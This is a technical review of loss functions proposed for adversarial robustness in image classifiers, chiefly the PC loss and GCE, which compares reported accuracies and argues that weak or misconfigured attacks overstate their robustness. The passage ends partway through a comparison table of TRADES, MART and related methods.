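Trained with the PC loss on CIFAR-10, VGG-13 had 30.2% accuracy under the CW attack and ResNet-56 had 3.3%. Much of this difference may come from the attack settings, because Li and colleagues ran CW for at most 100 steps on VGG-13 and 1,000 on ResNet-56.

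LeNet-5 on MNIST appears in both sets of tests, with identical figures except under CW. With 100 steps, CW left 42.2% accuracy for cross-entropy and 78.0% for the PC loss. With 1,000 steps, it left 0.0% and 30.1%. The 30.2% on VGG-13 is therefore not comparable with the 3.3% on ResNet-56. Both figures are the share of images for which CW found no successful change of any size, not robust accuracy at a stated budget.

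At a budget of 0.04, accuracy under PGD was 27.6% for VGG-13 and 10.2% for ResNet-56. Both groups used 40 steps, so the step count doesn't explain the difference. ResNet-56 did better under FGSM, with 58.4% against 53.1%, so it isn't simply the weaker network. Its accuracy fell by 48.2 points from one-step FGSM to 40-step PGD, compared with 25.5 points for VGG-13.

Li and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and their experiments leave several explanations open:

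- The decision boundaries of VGG-13 may really lie further from the images.
- PGD may search ResNet-56 more effectively. Its shortcuts give gradients a more direct route back to the pixels, which could help an attack that recomputes the gradient at every step.
- The training may have differed. Li and colleagues trained VGG-13 with Adam, whereas the GCE paper trained ResNet-56 with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum. If the "same parameters" they adopted for the comparison included the optimiser, then more than the network changed.

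The second explanation looks the most likely to matter. On VGG-13, raising the perturbation budget from 0.04 to 0.2 lowered accuracy under MIM only from 34.3% to 32.4%, which suggests that the attack was failing for reasons other than the size of the budget. Croce and Hein also identify ordinary PGD's fixed step size and use of cross-entropy as causes of overestimated robustness, and both groups used attacks with both features.

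Stronger attacks usually lower such figures even for adversarially trained networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network, trained with a fast form of adversarial training, that kept 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Neither Chen, Liang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, which did not yet exist when the GCE paper came out. Until someone runs a stronger attack on both PC networks, 10.2% is a safer guide than 27.6% to the loss's robustness on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

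### Transfer attacks and SPSA

Li and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, which don't use the target network's gradients. They generated adversarial examples on a three-layer network to attack LeNet-5 and on ResNet-56 to attack VGG-13. Against PGD examples with a perturbation size of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.5% for the network trained with cross-entropy and 42.2% for the one trained with the PC loss. On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.3, the accuracies were 61.1% and 85.6%.

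These tests may favour the PC loss. Li and colleagues do not state which loss they used to train the substitutes. If they used cross-entropy, as is usual, the substitutes resembled the baseline more than the PC network, so the adversarial images probably transferred better to the baseline. A fairer test would attack each network from a substitute trained with that network's loss.

SPSA gave the largest differences. At a budget of 0.3, it left these accuracies, in per cent:

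| Data | Cross-entropy | PC loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| KMNIST | 50.2 | 78.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.3 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| SVHN | 4.0 | 58.0 |

The network's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.3 is at most 7.5%, far below the 45.3% measured with SPSA. PGD had already reduced the same kind of network to 7.5% at a budget of 0.2, and every image within 0.2 of the original is also within 0.3. SPSA therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 37.8% of the test images.

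Li and colleagues report the attack's learning rate and the size of its trial changes, both 0.01, but not the number of random patterns per gradient estimate. That number made a large difference in the tests of the MMC loss. Their result still shows that the PC loss makes adversarial examples harder for this version of SPSA to find.

### Weak baselines on the larger datasets

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a GCE network as well, so all three losses went through their own training and attacks. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on clean images and at the largest budget, 0.015:

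| Data and attack | Cross-entropy | GCE | PC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 40.2 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.4 | 9.1 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-100, SPSA | 3.9 | 11.5 | 22.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 38.2 | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SPSA | 6.3 | 7.3 | 16.2 |

The cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100 is a poor baseline for its architecture. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022), a study of training small networks to imitate larger ones, reports 74.6% clean accuracy for an ordinary VGG-13. Even the PC network's 67.7% is low by that standard.

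Li and colleagues used the same cross-entropy warm-up for the PC network, so the two networks should have been similar after 150 epochs. Either the baseline got worse in its second 150 epochs, or both networks trained badly from the start and the PC loss then corrected this in the PC network. They started Adam's learning rate at 0.01, ten times the usual default, which may have contributed to the problem.

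Low clean accuracy also lowers a baseline's robust accuracy, because a network has to classify the clean image correctly before it can resist an attack on it. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. Under PGD at 0.005, the cross-entropy network kept 28% of its correct answers, the GCE network 38% and the PC network 84%. At 0.015 the shares were 1%, 14% and 78%. The PC loss keeps a large lead in these tests after the correction. The GCE network is the better comparison because its clean accuracy is close to the PC network's.

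All three networks perform poorly on Tiny ImageNet. The baseline of Li and colleagues reached 38.2% accuracy, whereas an ordinary VGG-13 reached 62.2% in *Similarity Transfer for Knowledge Distillation* (2021). Li and colleagues' GCE network reached 32.8%, far below the 61.4% that GCE's designers reported with a larger network. It was also less robust, keeping 1.0% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD at 0.015, whereas the designers' network kept 9.5% under 40 steps at 0.04. The claim that the PC loss suits datasets with many classes better than GCE therefore rests partly on a GCE network that performed much worse than the designers' version.

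The smaller budgets also make the results look better than the usual ones would. The largest, 0.015, is just under 4/255 and less than half of the 0.04 used on CIFAR-10. Because the two attacks are not comparable, the PC network's 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 27.6% on CIFAR-10 do not show that the loss works better on the harder dataset.

The step size raises another doubt. Li and colleagues report an attack step of 0.01 and give no other value for these two datasets. If they used it here, each step was twice the smallest budget of 0.005. Every step would then move each pixel value to one edge of its permitted range, and PGD could never try the values in between. But they can't have used 0.01 in all their tests. Ten BIM steps of that size can change a pixel by at most 0.1, so BIM would have produced the same images at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the PC network's accuracy on MNIST fell from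 72.0% to 48.6% to 39.5% across those budgets.

### Wider gaps and robust accuracy

The PC loss is supposed to work by widening the probability gap. On test images, it raised ResNet-56's average gap by 0.031 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.100 on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under PGD at 0.005 rose by 45 points on CIFAR-100 (11.4% to 56.7%) but by only 13.5 points on Tiny ImageNet (11.3% to 24.8%). If the wider gap caused the extra robustness, Tiny ImageNet should have gained more than CIFAR-100.

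Part of the mismatch arises because the robustness figures are for VGG-13 and the gap figures are for ResNet-56. A correctly classified image has a gap of at most 1 and a misclassified one has a negative gap, so the average gap over all test images cannot exceed the fraction classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-56 trained with cross-entropy had an average gap of 0.527, so it must have classified at least 52.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 40.2% for the VGG-13 baseline. With this better-trained baseline, the PC loss widened the average gap by only about 6%.

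Even allowing for the weak baseline, a 6% wider gap is far too small to explain the difference in accuracy between the two networks. If every image's gap grew by 6% and an attack closed it at the same rate as before, each image would withstand a change about 6% larger, equivalent to raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.0053. But the PC network kept 52.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while the cross-entropy network kept 11.4% at 0.005.

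Either the PC network's probabilities change much more slowly as the image changes, or PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. SPSA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 22.1% at the same budget of 0.015, so PGD's failures account for at least 30 points of the 52.6% accuracy under PGD.

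## The view that the gains come from failed attacks

PGD missed adversarial examples for many CIFAR-100 images when it attacked the PC network. Sceptics suspect that failed attacks explain most of the robustness these losses seem to add. Several similar defences did well in their designers' tests but lost nearly all their robust accuracy when other researchers used stronger attacks. The evidence against GCE and the PC loss is less direct, consisting of these precedents and inconsistencies in Li and colleagues' own results.

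### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three penalties on a network's logits. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. Clean logit pairing does the same for two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. They included it as a control to see what pairing achieved without adversarial examples, and it scored so well on MNIST and SVHN that they recommended it as a defence that needs little computation. They guessed that it worked by keeping logits small, so they also tested logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly.

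On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The attacks had to make the model assign each image to a chosen class within a perturbation limit of 16/255, using at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten such steps total at most 20/255, barely enough to reach that limit from the clean image.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye later reduced the accuracy of a pretrained ImageNet model to 0.6%. That model combined the pairing penalty with training on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining it with adversarial training. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may therefore describe different models.

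Mosbach and colleagues concentrated on the two cheap penalties. They trained their own networks, because Kannan and colleagues had released none for these methods, and attacked them with PGD at three strengths:

- **Default:** 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.
- **Longer:** 200 steps of about 0.2 on MNIST, and 400 steps of 4/255 on CIFAR-10.
- **Restarts:** the longer attack from 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, keeping the most harmful result for each image.

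The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Data and training | Default | Longer | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
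| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked more robust than adversarial training under the default attack but less robust under the strongest one. On MNIST, SPSA did not reveal that the robustness of logit squeezing was overestimated, since the model still had 54.1% accuracy after a single run.

Li and colleagues report 39.7% accuracy for the PC loss on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, measured against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01. Logit squeezing kept 70.6% against PGD with the same step count and step size. The PC loss figure doesn't show how much accuracy would remain under larger steps and thousands of restarts.

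Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Both penalties produced surfaces with many local maxima, so PGD can climb to a nearby peak that is too low to change the classifier's answer. For some images, they recorded the loss that PGD reached from each of 10,000 starting points. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above −log 0.1, or 2.30, guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. On some images, PGD exceeded 2.30 from only a few of the starting points.

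### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the MMC loss, which pulls each image's features towards a fixed centre for its class, to represent defences that replace cross-entropy.

The MMC network's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap wide enough to make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. This drop shouldn't happen if the original attack was working properly, but the modified attack still didn't break the defence.

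Tramèr and colleagues then stopped using softmax in the attack. They picked a wrong class, changed the image so that its features moved towards that class's centre, and repeated this for every wrong class. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

They describe the original evaluation as using only cross-entropy attacks, although Pang and colleagues also report attacks on the MMC loss itself. But an attack can raise the MMC loss without changing the predicted class. Suppose an image's features lie on the true class's centre, 10 units from the origin, and the attack pushes them straight outwards to 20 units. The loss rises from 0 to 50, but the true centre is still the nearest, at 10 units away compared with about 23 for every other centre, so the network still classifies the image correctly. An attack that pushes the features towards a particular wrong centre avoids this problem.

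Croce and Hein also broke the MMC loss, using AutoAttack. They tested two other defences that Li and colleagues discuss as related work because both try to separate the classes in feature space. Mustafa and colleagues' method trains with an objective based on class prototypes, and Taghanaki and colleagues' transforms the features with a kernel. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The last column counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

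| Defence | Designers' figure | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Prototypes, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 33.9 | 0.3 |
| Kernel, MNIST | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

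On the MMC network, AutoPGD with cross-entropy barely reduced accuracy from its clean value of 93.5%, while the same algorithm with a different objective reduced it to zero. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would also have misled an evaluator, because it left about a third of the images correctly classified on both CIFAR-10 defences that the other attacks broke. A weak result from a gradient-free attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence is robust.

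### Choosing an objective for the attack

The successful version of AutoPGD lowers a ratio of logit differences. Scaling the logits doesn't change this ratio, so scaling them up can't make the ratio's gradient vanish, though it can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

The plain logit gap is a partial remedy because its gradient scales in proportion to the logits instead of vanishing exponentially, though Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle still cause problems. In their comparison across models trained for per-pixel robustness, attacks using the logit gap left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the ratio, and never more than 5 points lower.

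Removing the effect of scale doesn't determine which false class the attack should target. If the false classes are almost equally probable, the untargeted ratio follows whichever is highest. AutoAttack's targeted version tries each of the nine most probable false classes and uses a slightly different denominator. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the targeted version lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than the untargeted ratio, even though the untargeted attack had five random starts. GCE is designed to make the false classes equally probable, so evaluators should use the targeted version to test it.

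Softmax saturation is less likely with the PC loss. With ten classes, the PC loss and its penalty on the logit gap balance at a gap of about 5.3, which leaves the false classes with small but usable probabilities. If trained PC networks reach a gap near that value, PGD must be failing on them for some other reason.

### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues describe how an attack can fail even when its gradients are large and accurate. An attack can close the logit gap by raising a false class's logit or lowering the true class's. If these require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows the larger gradient, which may lead away from the adversarial example.

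They illustrate this with a classifier that has one input, x, and two classes. Class 1 is correct, the clean input is x = 0, and the attacker may move x anywhere between −2 and +2. The following illustrative numbers produce the situation they describe:

| x | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 8 | −2 (wrong answer) |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| +2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Near x = 0, moving right lowers the true logit by 2 per unit and the false logit by 1 per unit. The gap shrinks by 1 per unit, so the attack moves right and stops at +2, where the answer is still correct. The adversarial example is on the left, where the false logit rises steeply. An attack that maximized only the false logit would move left from the start and find it.

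A random starting point can solve the problem in one dimension, but an image has thousands of dimensions. On a network trained with adversarial interpolation, ordinary PGD left 72.5% accuracy, and 100 restarts of 400-step PGD still left 70.7%. Ma and colleagues' own attack, margin decomposition, reduced it to 45.1%. It spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on one logit, switching logits between restarts, and then attacks the full gap between the two.

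On six of the 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 defences tested, margin decomposition lowered accuracy by more than two points beyond the best of the other untargeted attacks. Ordinary PGD had overestimated the robust accuracy of three of these six by 22 to 28 points, and all three used label smoothing. AutoAttack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that PGD missed. Replacing two of its four attacks with margin decomposition lowered accuracy by at most another 0.4 points.

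To test label smoothing separately, Ma and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without it, using a smoothing parameter of 0.5. These are the accuracies at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 26.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean images, label smoothing | 48.1 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 56.9 | 45.3 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial training, label smoothing | 59.1 | 51.2 | 44.5 |

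They suggest that label smoothing drives the false classes towards equal scores, which makes the gradients of those classes' logits small. The true class's gradient then dominates the attack.

GCE also drives the false classes towards equal scores, and its results look similar. At the slightly larger budget of 0.04, the GCE network kept 41.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and 5.9% under PGD. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differ and none of these studies used margin decomposition on GCE. The same reasoning applies less well to the PC loss, which at its published margin does not equalise the false classes for most of training.

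### Checking the PC loss for masking

Li and colleagues give three arguments that their method doesn't mask gradients. They say that iterative attacks do better than one-step FGSM, that white-box attacks do better than black-box ones, and that a larger budget always makes attacks more successful, with a success rate close to 100% at a budget such as 0.3. All three arguments are based on published signs of gradient masking, but Li and colleagues' own results contradict parts of each.

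The first two arguments can be checked on VGG-13 trained with the PC loss. The figures are accuracies in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column shows accuracy on adversarial images generated with MIM on a substitute network.

| Data and budget | PGD | MIM | FGSM | Transferred MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 27.6 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 14.6 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
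| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 7.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| SVHN, 0.04 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 |
| SVHN, 0.12 | 22.0 | 27.6 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| SVHN, 0.2 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 17.1 | 16.2 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.04, the attacks rank in the expected order. At both larger budgets, one-step FGSM beat 40-step MIM, and MIM reduced accuracy more when it computed the images on a substitute network than when it used the target's own gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 0.2, MIM left 32.4% accuracy with the target's gradients and 11.2% with the substitute's. On SVHN at 0.2, MIM transferred from the substitute beat every white-box attack that Li and colleagues ran.

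A badly configured attack could produce such results without any masking. That is plausible on KMNIST, where BIM was far weaker than FGSM against both the cross-entropy and PC networks. The explanation is weaker here, because white-box MIM reduced the cross-entropy network to 0.0% accuracy in all six settings above, so something about the PC network made the same attack fail.

Ma and colleagues saw a milder version of this. On three of four networks with strongly imbalanced gradients, an attack with momentum did worse than ordinary PGD, and they suggest that momentum carries the attack further in the wrong direction. The PC network may have the same problem, but finding out would require measuring its gradients.

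The results on ResNet-56 are more favourable to the PC loss. All the iterative attacks beat FGSM there, though MIM's lead at 0.2 is less than a percentage point (11.2% against 12.0%).

The second argument fails most clearly on CIFAR-100, where the PC network kept 22.1% accuracy under SPSA, 52.6% under PGD and 48.9% under MIM. Li and colleagues base the argument on their results for the smaller datasets and do not discuss this case. SPSA was weaker than PGD against the cross-entropy and GCE networks on CIFAR-100, so the reversal is specific to the PC network.

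The third argument is partly right. Accuracy under every white-box attack on the five smaller datasets falls each time the budget increases. But on CIFAR-10, multiplying the budget by five lowered accuracy under MIM by less than two percentage points. The claim that attacks almost always succeed at a budget of 0.3 holds only for Fashion-MNIST, where PGD reduced accuracy to 4.6%. Accuracy under PGD was still 39.7% on MNIST and 33.2% on KMNIST, and the white-box tests on colour images stopped at 0.2.

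High accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 does not by itself indicate masking, since adversarially trained networks keep about 88% accuracy under strong attacks. A budget of 0.5 would be a better test, because the attacker could then make all the images identical by turning every pixel mid-grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence based on error-correcting codes with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at 0.5. They took this as proof that the attack had failed, and later reduced the defence's accuracy at 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

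A defence can pass all these checks and still be less robust than it appears. Ma and colleagues applied five standard checks to four networks with imbalanced gradients, and all four passed. On the adversarial-interpolation network, PGD fooled 27.5% of images, FGSM 23.1%, SPSA 24.8% and a transfer attack 10.9%. With an unlimited budget, PGD fooled every image, and random sampling found nothing that PGD had missed. Yet margin decomposition left only 45.1% of images correctly classified, so about 55% were wrong.

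### Accuracy under an attack with no budget

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no upper limit on the size of the change, so an adversarial example always exists. An unlimited attacker could turn a picture of a 3 into any other picture, including one that the network classifies as an 8. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image, its search has failed. The image may still be hard to attack with small changes, but the failed search does not measure that.

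On MNIST, increasing the attack from 100 iterations to 1,000 cut the PC network's accuracy from 78.0% to 30.1% and the cross-entropy network's to 0.0%. PGD had already reduced the cross-entropy network to 0.8% at a budget of 0.3, so adversarial examples existed for almost every image, and 100 iterations were too few to find them. At Li and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, 100 iterations probably could not change the pixels much.

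The difference at 1,000 iterations shows that the PC loss makes adversarial examples harder for this attack to find. They could be further from the original images, or the attack could have more trouble reaching them. The average size of the successful changes would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy.

### How much robustness could remain

Signs of masking show that an attack missed some adversarial examples, but not how many images have one within the budget. For the PC loss, the strongest attacks Li and colleagues ran put robust accuracy at no more than 39.5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, 10.2% on CIFAR-10 at 0.04 with ResNet-56, and 22.1% on CIFAR-100 at 0.015. The true values could be close to these figures or close to zero.

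Earlier results make low values more likely on colour images. Without adversarial examples in training, clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and the MMC loss all ended below 2% on CIFAR-10. The outcome on MNIST is less certain, because Kanai and colleagues found that small-logit methods kept a lead of about 10 points over cross-entropy there, even under a targeted attack.

A stronger attack doesn't always remove the whole gain. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing without further adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for a network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. But the pairing penalty uses adversarial examples, so this is weak support for methods that use none. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether the gain was real or whether the attack had missed more adversarial examples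 because the loss surface was distorted.

Only a proof can set a lower limit on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, a proof guaranteed robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. But that network's designers had trained it to make the proof possible. Mosbach and colleagues note that such training can interfere with the defence an evaluator wants to measure, and that the methods did not scale to ImageNet at the time.

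### What a convincing test would need

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. For all but one of 49 non-random models, it found lower accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Tramèr and colleagues think automatic attacks are not enough. Nearly all of the thirteen defences they examined had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks, which still missed adversarial examples. They also warn that BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. The long lists of attacks in the GCE and PC papers therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

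An adaptive attack that maximises the PC loss would achieve nothing new, although maximising the training loss is the obvious way to attack a defence that changes it. While the true class's probability is below the margin of 0.995, both cross-entropy and the PC loss rise whenever that probability falls, so their gradients have the same sign at every pixel and FGSM or PGD would take exactly the same steps with either. Above 0.9975 the PC loss and its gradient are zero, so an attack that started there would never move. An objective based on the probability gap would also be weak at high confidence, because softmax is nearly flat there. The targeted logit ratio avoids these problems, and margin decomposition would test for imbalanced gradients.

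Targeted attacks are slow because they repeat the search for each class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, propose a faster untargeted attack that starts AutoPGD with cross-entropy and then switches to the untargeted logit ratio. Their best version also uses a few early steps to push each image away from its tenth most probable class. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the targeted attack reduced it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. Using cross-entropy throughout reduced it only to 70.28%. They tested the method on robust networks, and it may be less effective on a network that masks gradients.

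The pattern has changed little since 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them, with adversarial training as the main empirical exception. Neither GCE nor the PC loss is among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked or the seventeen that Ma and colleagues tested, and neither appears in the main AutoAttack results. Li and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could train PC networks and run these attacks on them.

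## The view that new losses belong inside adversarial training

Attacks broke logit squeezing and the MMC loss in networks trained only on clean images. Many researchers credit robustness to the adversarial examples used in training and claim only that the loss determines how well the network uses them. Even Li and colleagues say they aim only to show that the PC loss can add to adversarial training, not to beat it.

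Results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, suggest that robustness requires training on adversarial examples. The leaderboard tests published networks with AutoAttack and uses a lower figure if another evaluation finds one. In April 2026, its ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, of a similar type, had 44.04% under attack. A new loss therefore has to beat cross-entropy trained on the same adversarial examples, so the quality of that baseline is very important.

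### GCE and the PC loss on adversarial examples

Chen, Liang and colleagues added guided complement entropy (GCE) to Mądry and colleagues' min-max adversarial training. They kept cross-entropy for the inner step, which generates the adversarial images, and used GCE only to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, they used 10 attack steps in training and 40 in testing.

Using GCE in adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 41.50% to 41.57% at a budget of 0.04, or seven of the 10,000 test images. At 0.08 accuracy rose from 12.93% to 13.16%, and the gain on MNIST was 0.18 points. A second training run could easily reverse differences this small, though the paper's abstract calls the gain "noticeable". When models were trained only on clean images, GCE had raised accuracy at 0.04 from 0% to 5.9%, so almost none of its apparent benefit carried over to adversarial training.

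Li and colleagues report much larger gains. These are accuracies under PGD, in per cent, at a budget of 0.3 for the greyscale sets and 0.04 for CIFAR-10:

| Data | Cross-entropy, adversarial training | GCE, adversarial training | PC loss, adversarial training | PC loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 26.8 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| KMNIST | 37.2 | 0.5 | 48.7 | 33.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 2.7 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
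| CIFAR-10 | 11.4 | – | 33.7 | 27.6 |

The CIFAR-10 baseline of 11.4% is about 30 points below the one in the GCE paper, at the same budget. Several differences in training could explain the gap. Li and colleagues made only half of each batch adversarial, so half the training signal rewarded accuracy on clean images. They used five attack steps instead of ten, and budgets between 0 and 0.1, so many training images carried changes much smaller or larger than the 0.04 used in the test. They probably also used a different network and optimiser, VGG-13 with Adam.

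For the greyscale datasets, the training examples came from one-step FGSM. Networks can learn to resist that single step and still fail against iterative attacks. The MNIST baseline did fail against them, with 3.2% accuracy, compared with more than 89% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

The PC loss scored 22 points above a baseline that had learned little from its adversarial examples, but about eight points below ordinary cross-entropy trained with the GCE paper's recipe. Adversarial training raised the PC loss's score by only six points. PGD had missed many adversarial examples on PC networks trained on clean images, so part of the 33.7% may also come from examples it missed.

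Another reason for doubt is that the PC loss has a weak gradient when the true class has a low probability, as it often does on adversarial images.

### Small logits in adversarial training

Kanai and colleagues tested their bounded logit function (BLF) against a better baseline, comparing it with logit squeezing and label smoothing when all three were trained on seven-step PGD examples with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, under two gradient-free attacks. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

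| Network and attack | Cross-entropy | Logit squeezing | Label smoothing | BLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SPSA | 56.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-18, Square Attack | 54.5 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10, SPSA | 60.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Square Attack | 59.7 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 60.9 |

BLF gains one to two points in three of the four rows and loses 0.7 points in the fourth. It does best under 100-step PGD on both networks. Kanai and colleagues suggest that BLF suits adversarial training because it leaves the training objective unchanged, whereas the extra terms in the other two methods may disturb the min-max problem.

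Kanai and colleagues again tuned each method's parameter separately for each attack. Plain cross-entropy has no such parameter, so the comparison slightly favours all three methods.

BLF also cut the average operator norm of ResNet-18's convolution layers from 17.1 to 4.4. This norm is a rough limit on how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. Yet robust accuracy under these attacks changed by at most two points, so the norm is a poor guide to how much robustness to expect.

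Gradient-free attacks are often too weak to show whether such small differences are real. Label smoothing's apparent gain in adversarial training disappeared under Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack, and BLF also needs testing against an attack that strong.

### TRADES and MART

GCE, the PC loss and BLF began as ways to train on clean images. Other researchers designed losses for adversarial training from the start, and two of those losses became standard baselines.

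Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published TRADES in 2019. It trains for accuracy on the clean image x and separately asks the network to give similar probabilities on the attacked image x′:

L_TRADES = −log f_y(x) + (1/λ) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k), summed over all classes

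The divergence is zero when the two sets are equal. The cat photograph has clean probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If an attack changes the cat and dog probabilities to 0.482 each, the divergence is about 0.11. With 1/λ = 6, it adds 0.64 to a clean loss of 0.35, so most of the loss comes from the change in the network's output. Lowering λ puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

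TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing but compares probabilities instead of logits. The comparison does not use the label, so if the network classifies a cat as a dog with the same probabilities before and after the attack, the second term of the TRADES loss is zero.

MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues published in 2020, deals with this case by treating images differently when the network already gets them wrong. Its loss is:

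L_MART = −log f_y(x′) − log(1 − max f_j(x′)) + λ · (1 − f_y(x)) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The maximum is over the false classes j. The factor 1 − f_y(x) gives the comparison more weight when the model assigns the true class a low probability on the clean image. The middle term penalises the most probable false class on the attacked image, which is close to what Li and colleagues intended the PC loss to do.

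MART singles out the most probable false class. If an attacked image has probabilities of 0.5 for the true class, 0.4 for the most probable false class and 0.1 for the third class, the first two terms of the loss push the three logits by +0.83, −0.80 and −0.03. Nearly all the downward push therefore falls on the most probable false class. Cross-entropy and the PC loss at its published margin both push that class down only four times as hard as the third.

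MART is therefore a fairer test than the PC loss of whether concentrating on the strongest rival helps. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) compares MART with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MAIL, a method that gives some training images more weight than others. All four used WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are percentages at 8/255, and CW here means 20 steps of PGD on the logit gap.

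| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.23 | 56.32 | 54.95 | 51.92 |
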